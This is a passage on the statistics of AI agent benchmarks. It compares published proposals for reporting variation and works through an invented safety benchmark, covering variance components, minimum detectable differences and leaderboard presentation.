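Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Keeping them separate prevents readers from mistaking a capable agent for a reliable one. But some of the measures need their own error bars. The robustness measures divide the success rate under altered conditions by the normal rate and cap the result at 1, so chance can lower the score but can't raise it above 1. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks and the alteration has no effect. With one run per task in each condition, its robustness score would average about 0.94, which looks like a small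 weakness.

Government guidance has addressed a narrower point. In a paper published by NIST, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to say whether an interval covers new items. Evaluators could do this without mentioning the scaffold.

| Proposal | What it asks for about variation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Several runs, intervals, a judge audit | Item-level results, other scaffolds, variance components |
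| Rabanser and colleagues | Repeated runs, reworded prompts, faults and changed tool formats | A second scaffold or grader |
| Yu and colleagues | Recorded settings, uncertainty estimates, safety margins | How much each source contributes |
| Keller and colleagues | Whether the interval covers new items | Scaffolds |
| Anand | The set of judges, repetition, the minimum detectable difference | Scaffolds, since the data are chat answers |
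| Hardy and colleagues | The object of measurement, several scaffolds, reliability for the stated claim | Graders |

The proposals mostly complement each other, so a benchmark could combine them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a measured failure rate by a safety margin that allows for untested conditions, as engineers do with loads. This is the hardest proposal to apply, because a margin chosen without variance estimates is mostly a judgement about how cautious to be.

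### A results section for an invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, with four variants of each of 50 office scenarios. Testers run eight models in the partial design, using one variant of each scenario for the subsample. The table gives the rates of unsafe actions for two of the models, based on the first run of each item.

| | Scaffold 1 (200 items) | Scaffold 2 (50 items) | Scaffold 3 (50 items) | Average |
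|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22% | 24% | 16% | 20.7% |
| Model B | 13% | 16% | 14% | 14.3% |
| Gap in points | 9 | 8 | 2 | 6.3 |

A second table gives the variance components, as standard deviations so that readers can compare them with the gaps.

| Source | Standard deviation in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 2 to 12 |
| Model by scaffold | 4 | 1 to 8 |
| Model by item | 17 | 14 to 20 |
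| Chance within runs | 28 | 27 to 30 |

The results paragraph could then read as follows:

> In scaffold 1, model A acted unsafely on 44 of 200 items and model B on 26, a gap of 9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 16.4, allowing for related items). Both models failed 12 items, only A failed 32, and only B failed 14. Three of A's outputs and five of B's were invalid and count as safe. Counting them as unsafe would reduce the gap to 8 points. When 50 of the items were run three times, A's result changed on 12 items and B's on 9. A second judge, from another developer, agreed with the first on 480 of 500 runs. Across all 500, the gap was 7 points using the first judge's ratings and 6 using the second's. Model A is therefore less safe than model B in scaffold 1, on scenarios of this kind. Averaged over three scaffolds, the gap is 6.3 points, which is below the minimum detectable difference of 9.9 (8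 to 15, given the uncertainty about the interaction), so the results don't establish which model is safer in other scaffolds.

A decision study would also show how many scaffolds and runs are needed to settle the open question. With these components, running all 200 items once in each of six scaffolds would lower the minimum difference to 6.1 points, at 1,200 runs per model. A company that will only use scaffold 1 has no reason to test the other five.

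Many readers will still quote only the 22% and the 13%. A leaderboard can make these scores less misleading by listing "model A in scaffold 1" instead of "model A", and by printing the minimum detectable difference above the column of scores. Grouping systems into ties works less well. If the minimum detectable difference is 7 points and three systems score 10%, 15% and 20%, the middle system ties with both of the others, but those two differ from each other, so no grouping describes all three pairs correctly.
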